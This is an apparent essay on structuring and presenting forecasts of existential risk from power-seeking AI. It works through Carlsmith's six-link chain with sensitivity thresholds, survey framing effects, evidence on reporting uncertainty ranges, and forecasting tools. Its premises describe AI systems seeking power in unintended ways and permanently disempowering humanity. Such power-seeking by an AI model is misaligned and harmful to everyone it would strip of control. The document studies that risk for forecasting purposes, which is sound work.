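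The analyst should also merge and split the highest-ranked links. It helps to have one group estimate the probability of a whole link and another group estimate its parts. If the first group gives the link 40%, and the second gives its two halves 70% and 75%, which multiply to about 53%, the way the question is divided may be affecting the answer. A conclusion such as "what happens after deployment matters more than whether there are incentives to build" is more reliable if it holds under several reasonable ways of dividing the chain.

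New estimates should come from new people where possible, and from the same people after a few weeks. Before estimating late links, assessors can write a short account of how the earlier steps happened, which may help them imagine a world in which those steps did happen. The analyst can then recalculate the ranking for each person and record how often each link comes in the top two. Averaging everyone's figures first would hide how much the rankings differ between people.

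Finally, the map should include a branch for other routes. People should estimate its size before they see the rest of the map, because a detailed diagram can make omissions hard to notice. The estimate will be rough and can be too high as well as too low. Kaufman's first list had so many "other" categories that together they gave a 75% chance of failure, which he later decided was too high.

The analyst can try several probabilities for this branch and see when the advice changes. If there are no other routes, halving the probability of one of Carlsmith's links halves the total risk. If other routes add an independent 10% risk, the same change lowers the total only from 14.6% to 12.3%, so time may be better spent looking for ways to reduce the other risks.

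These checks need repeating when the evidence changes. Workshop participants suggested recording the assumptions behind each figure and updating the model after events such as the release of a much more capable AI, not only on a fixed schedule. If new systems raised the chance that APS systems are feasible from 65% to 95%, that link would fall from joint third in the ranking to joint last. Making it certain would then multiply Carlsmith's total by only 1.05.

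## How should the findings be presented so that readers argue about the links?

An analyst can find the links that matter and still present them in a way that leaves readers arguing about the total. Carlsmith's total is 5% and the superforecasters' is 1%, but *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* points out that his figures for the first four premises multiply to 13.5% and theirs to about 10%. Both sides therefore give similar chances to trillion-dollar damage from power-seeking AI by 2070. Most of their disagreement is about what happens after that damage, which readers can't tell from the totals alone.

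### What a headline number does to a discussion

A total can depend heavily on how the question is asked. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when they answered in percentages. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample saw examples of unlikely events and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median estimate was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

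Critics blame anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to a number they already have in mind. Most percentages people see are between 1 and 99, so 1% may feel like the smallest sensible answer. But the follow-up changed both the scale and the examples, and the examples could also have acted as anchors, so we can't tell which change mattered.

Experts' answers seem more stable under smaller changes. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey of AI researchers, three randomly assigned versions of a question about the risk from AI each had a median answer of 5% or 10% in 2023. The versions differed in details such as whether the question set a hundred-year limit, a much smaller change than switching from percentages to odds.

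A total also gives critics little to argue with except the number. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher, regretted taking part in the AI Impacts survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that the survey emphasised extinction "without specifying by which mechanism". Katja Grace, who led the research, replied that it is important to know what most of the researchers think. A survey can show that, but it doesn't give van Erven a causal step to dispute.

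The discussion in *A model-based approach to AI existential risk* was more specific. Participants pointed out that market interest rates don't seem to reflect any expectation of transformative AI soon, and that few outsiders have examined the arguments closely. They recommended giving such outside evidence more weight than the model does by default. Anyone who agrees can change that setting and see how the total changes. This is only an anecdote, though, since nobody compared the discussion with that of a similar group given just the total.

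### Do ranges cost trust?

Writers often leave out ranges because they fear looking unsure. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) provides the best evidence on this, from four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth experiment with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website.

In the first experiment, people read a short text about UK unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second group also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third read that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table combines the four online experiments and shows the average difference from the estimate-only group, in standard deviations.

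| | Range beside the estimate | Statement in words |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in its source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

Giving a numerical range reduces readers' trust only a little, and considerably less than a vague warning does. When a BBC article gave the unemployment rate as 3.9% "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)", readers trusted the figure about as much as when the article gave no range.

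A report should probably give both a central figure and a range. In the one experiment that tested this, a range lowered trust when it replaced the central figure but not when it appeared beside it. Adding the word "estimated" did not make a number seem less certain. Opponents of immigration trusted migration figures less than other people did but reacted to ranges in the same way, which is mildly reassuring for a subject as divisive as AI risk.

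Halving or doubling the width of a range did not significantly change how uncertain the number seemed. This is a serious problem for AI forecasts, where the high end of a range can be a hundred times the low end. Writers should explain what the width means.

All of these experiments used measurable facts about the present or past, and van der Bles and colleagues measured trust, not what people argued about afterwards. A later paper, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), found that reactions differ between countries and called for more research on the width of ranges. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (2019) describes studies in which 25% to 49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, but 8% to 20% saw them as a sign of the opposite.

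### A reporting format

A report on an AI forecast could follow this order:

1. Show the map before any numbers, so that readers can object to a missing route before they have a total in mind. *AI X-Risk* warns that people who don't unpack the structure behind a forecast may put their effort into the wrong uncertainties.
2. Word each link so that someone can dispute it without disputing the others.
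3. Give each link a central figure, a range and a source.
4. Pick out the few links with the largest swing. A tornado diagram does this well.
5. State the value at which each of those links would change the conclusion.
6. Give the total last, as a central figure with a range.

Wording the links is the hardest part. Carlsmith's third premise compares how hard it is to build safe systems with how hard it is to build unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy. A reader who agrees that safety is hard might still give the premise a low probability because they expect unsafe systems to look too dangerous to use. Their answer would look like optimism about engineering.

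Carlsmith says that more precise premises would make disagreement easier, but that too much precision can exclude relevant scenarios. For example, his figure of a trillion dollars of damage gives readers something definite to argue about, but he notes that an AI system could gain power mainly by peaceful means, such as selling valuable goods and services. If a forecaster treats the figure as a strict test, a takeover of that kind might not count.

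For a chain, the threshold in step 5 is simple to calculate. If a link has probability p and the total is P, the total reaches a chosen level T when the link reaches

p × T / P

If this is more than 100%, changing that link alone isn't enough. The formula holds the other links fixed, so a reader who disagrees about several of them needs to recalculate. Whatever the other figures are, every link in a chain must be at least as probable as the total. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that nearly everyone loses power can't get a total above 5% from this chain, even if they are certain of every other link.

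The report should give thresholds in both directions, because sceptical and concerned readers often have different cruxes, as the Forecasting Research Institute found.

Experiments support using numerical ranges instead of vague warnings, and there is some evidence for keeping a central figure beside the range. The order, the wording of links and the rest of the format, including the threshold statements, are based on practice and on the arithmetic in earlier sections. No published experiment seems to have tested whether these choices make readers argue about links. Researchers could test this cheaply by randomly giving readers a version with the total first or last, asking for comments, and counting how many mention a particular link.

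### A specimen for Carlsmith's chain

The ranges in this example come from ten sets of figures, one from each of the nine reviewers who answered every premise and one made up of the superforecasters' medians. Each range runs from the second-lowest figure to the second-highest, so that one extreme answer can't set either end.

*Will power-seeking AI cause an existential catastrophe by 2070?*

Feasible → strong incentives → safe systems much harder to build → trillion-dollar damage → nearly everyone loses power → existential catastrophe

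All six links must hold. APS systems are highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power would help them.

| Claim, if the ones above it hold | Figure | Range | Carlsmith's basis, and a reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 30% to 80% | His own forecast of AI progress, which he doesn't argue for in the report |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 50% to 90% | Planning and awareness help with many tasks, but collections of specialised systems might do the same work |
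| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 15% to 75% | Developers don't directly control a system's goals, but training and testing might remove most dangerous tendencies |
| Deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% to 90% | Less careful developers put pressure on the rest, but smaller incidents might prompt precautions first |
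| Nearly everyone permanently loses power | 40% | 5% to 90% | Things already look dire by this point, but people might contain the systems, for example with large-scale bans |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 50% to 98% | A brief judgement; a future shaped by AI might still be valuable |

These three links have the largest swings:

| Link | Total across the link's range | Total falls below 1% if the link is below | Total rises above 10% if the link is above |
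|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly everyone loses power | 0.6% to 11.6% | 7.8% | 78% |
| Safe systems much harder to build | 1.9% to 9.6% | 7.8% | 78% |
| Trillion-dollar damage | 2.0% to 7.1% | 12.7% | Not possible alone |

To get above 10% by this chain, you must believe at least one of the following:

- If AI does a trillion dollars of damage, there is more than a 78% chance that nearly everyone goes on to lose power.
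- There is more than a 78% chance that safe systems are much harder to build.
- At least two of the six figures are too low. For example, raising both 40% figures to 56% is enough.

A reader who believes that people would stop the damage from spreading to everyone at least 93% of the time will get an estimate below 1%.

The chain leaves out other routes to the same catastrophe. If you think those routes together have an independent chance of a little over 5%, the combined risk is above 10%, even with the probabilities of the links unchanged.

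The total is about 5%, with a range of 0.2% to 30%. The high end is about 150 times the low end, so we can't tell from the total whether the risk is small. Carlsmith's figures date from 2021, and he has since raised his total to more than 10%. The other figures date from 2023 or earlier.

*End of specimen.*

The range for the total comes from multiplying each source's own six figures together, then again taking the second-lowest and second-highest results. Multiplying the six low ends together and the six high ends together would give a range of 0.01% to 43%, but no single source gives either set of figures.

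The thresholds also make it easier to update the page. If someone now thinks APS systems are 95% likely to be feasible, their overall forecast is 7.5%, and raising just one of the 40% links above about 53% would take it past 10%.

### What existing tools let a reader contest

The Map of AI Futures, a personal project from 2024, is an interactive flowchart whose paths end in good, ambiguous or existentially bad outcomes. Readers who disagree with a probability can change it with a slider. They can also click on a state to assume the world has reached it and see what follows, so they can discuss a late link without first agreeing on the early ones. They can share their figures through a personal web address, but the creator ran out of time to add a side-by-side comparison or links to further reading. The "doom debate" map includes a comparison, which runs the swap test.

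Readers can change the structure of the Map of AI Futures only by copying its code and editing it. One early user's settings gave an 8.9% chance of extinction and a 1.1% chance of a good future, while the user's own estimates were 10% and 88%. The user suspected that the map lacked a few key paths. Anyone who compared only the extinction figures, which nearly matched, would have missed the disagreement about a good future.

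Metaculus' *Introducing Radiant, a networked forecasting tool for strategic decision-makers* (2026) describes how users connect forecasts, policies and trends themselves on a visual map, while AI helps them write questions and find connections they might have missed. Clients have used Radiant to study military disempowerment and job losses from AI. When Metaculus announced it in February 2026, Radiant was a prototype for a limited group of early users. Metaculus was still planning tools that would let several people, including people who disagree, work on the same map.

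AMTAIR, described in Meyer's master's thesis *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2025), uses language models to turn a written argument into a Bayesian network. A model first lists the claims and identifies which influence which. It then looks for a probability for every entry in the network's probability tables, and has to interpret words such as "likely" where the text gives no number. A person can correct the structure before the model adds any probabilities, so readers can dispute the structure and the probabilities separately. AMTAIR turned Carlsmith's report into a network of 23 variables and 29 arrows.

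*Appendix M* of the thesis gives structural F1 scores of 0.75 to 0.80 for well-structured arguments. F1 is a measure of accuracy that reaches 1 only if the system finds everything it should and adds nothing wrong. Performance was about 20% worse on informal blog posts. The extracted probabilities were within 15 percentage points of experts' estimates in 70% of cases. Two people working independently on the same texts agreed on about 85% of the main causal relationships, but the correlation between their probabilities was only about 0.6.

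These scores call for caution because the appendix doesn't give the number of documents behind them, and the chapter on the system's design, *AMTAIR*, says that comprehensive validation "remains future work". A 15-point error can also be very large for an improbable link. If the system read the superforecasters' 5% for the loss of power as 20%, their total would quadruple.

The thesis contains the kind of mistakes a reader would need to catch. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* rewords Carlsmith's last two premises and gives them as 50% and 65%, but his report has 40% and 95%. In the design chapter's sprinkler example, a table gives the sprinkler a 45% chance of running and the grass a 32% chance of being wet, but the conditional probabilities in the same table imply 32% for the sprinkler and 45% for the grass.

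In *Discussion*, Meyer accepts that automatic extraction has inherent limits and relies on human review to correct it. AMTAIR processed one paper in under two minutes, while each human expert took four to six hours, so it could be useful for first drafts. The person who wrote the argument should then check the draft before anyone treats the network as their view.

### Objections to the format

Sliders and tables can make guesses look like measurements. A reader who moves a slider from 40% to 43% and sees the total change from 5.1% to 5.5% may think the difference means something, although Carlsmith's central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. Designers could offer a few widely spaced options, such as 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% and 60%, and round the total. They should also let people enter odds, because a slider that moves in whole percentage points can't be set to 1 in 1,000.

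Putting the total last won't stop people from quoting it. In the Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news*, van der Bles says "estimated numbers with major uncertainties get reported as absolutes". The best a writer can do is include a link in the most quotable sentence, for example: "The risk is about 5% if there is a 40% chance that a trillion-dollar AI disaster leads to nearly everyone losing power." Nobody has tested whether journalists would keep the second half, but the BBC experiment suggests they have little reason to fear printing a range.

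Detail can hide the main point. A reader who opens a network of 23 variables may not notice that most of the disagreement is about whether people could contain a misbehaving AI. A report can partly solve this by opening with a short version, like Carlsmith's three-premise one, and letting readers expand each part. Splitting a link can lower its rank, so the author should calculate the swings for both the short and detailed versions.

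The most serious objection is that an author can choose links, ranges and thresholds that favour a conclusion. Eli Lifland, for example, complains that Carlsmith's framing biases people towards low estimates. Carlsmith acknowledges a possible bias in the other direction, because the people he talks to most about AI risk tend to worry about it.

The choice of ranges can be just as important. In the specimen, the loss-of-power link can raise the total above 10%. If the ranges ran only from Carlsmith's figures to the superforecasters', no link could raise it above 7.4%, and a reader might conclude that the total could not reach 10%.

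Publishing the figures makes such choices visible, but readers can't easily see what an author left out. A good safeguard is to ask someone who disagrees with the conclusion to choose the ranges and draw a rival map before the author calculates the totals. If the critic's map has a link that the author's lacks, the report should show both maps and explain the difference before giving either total.
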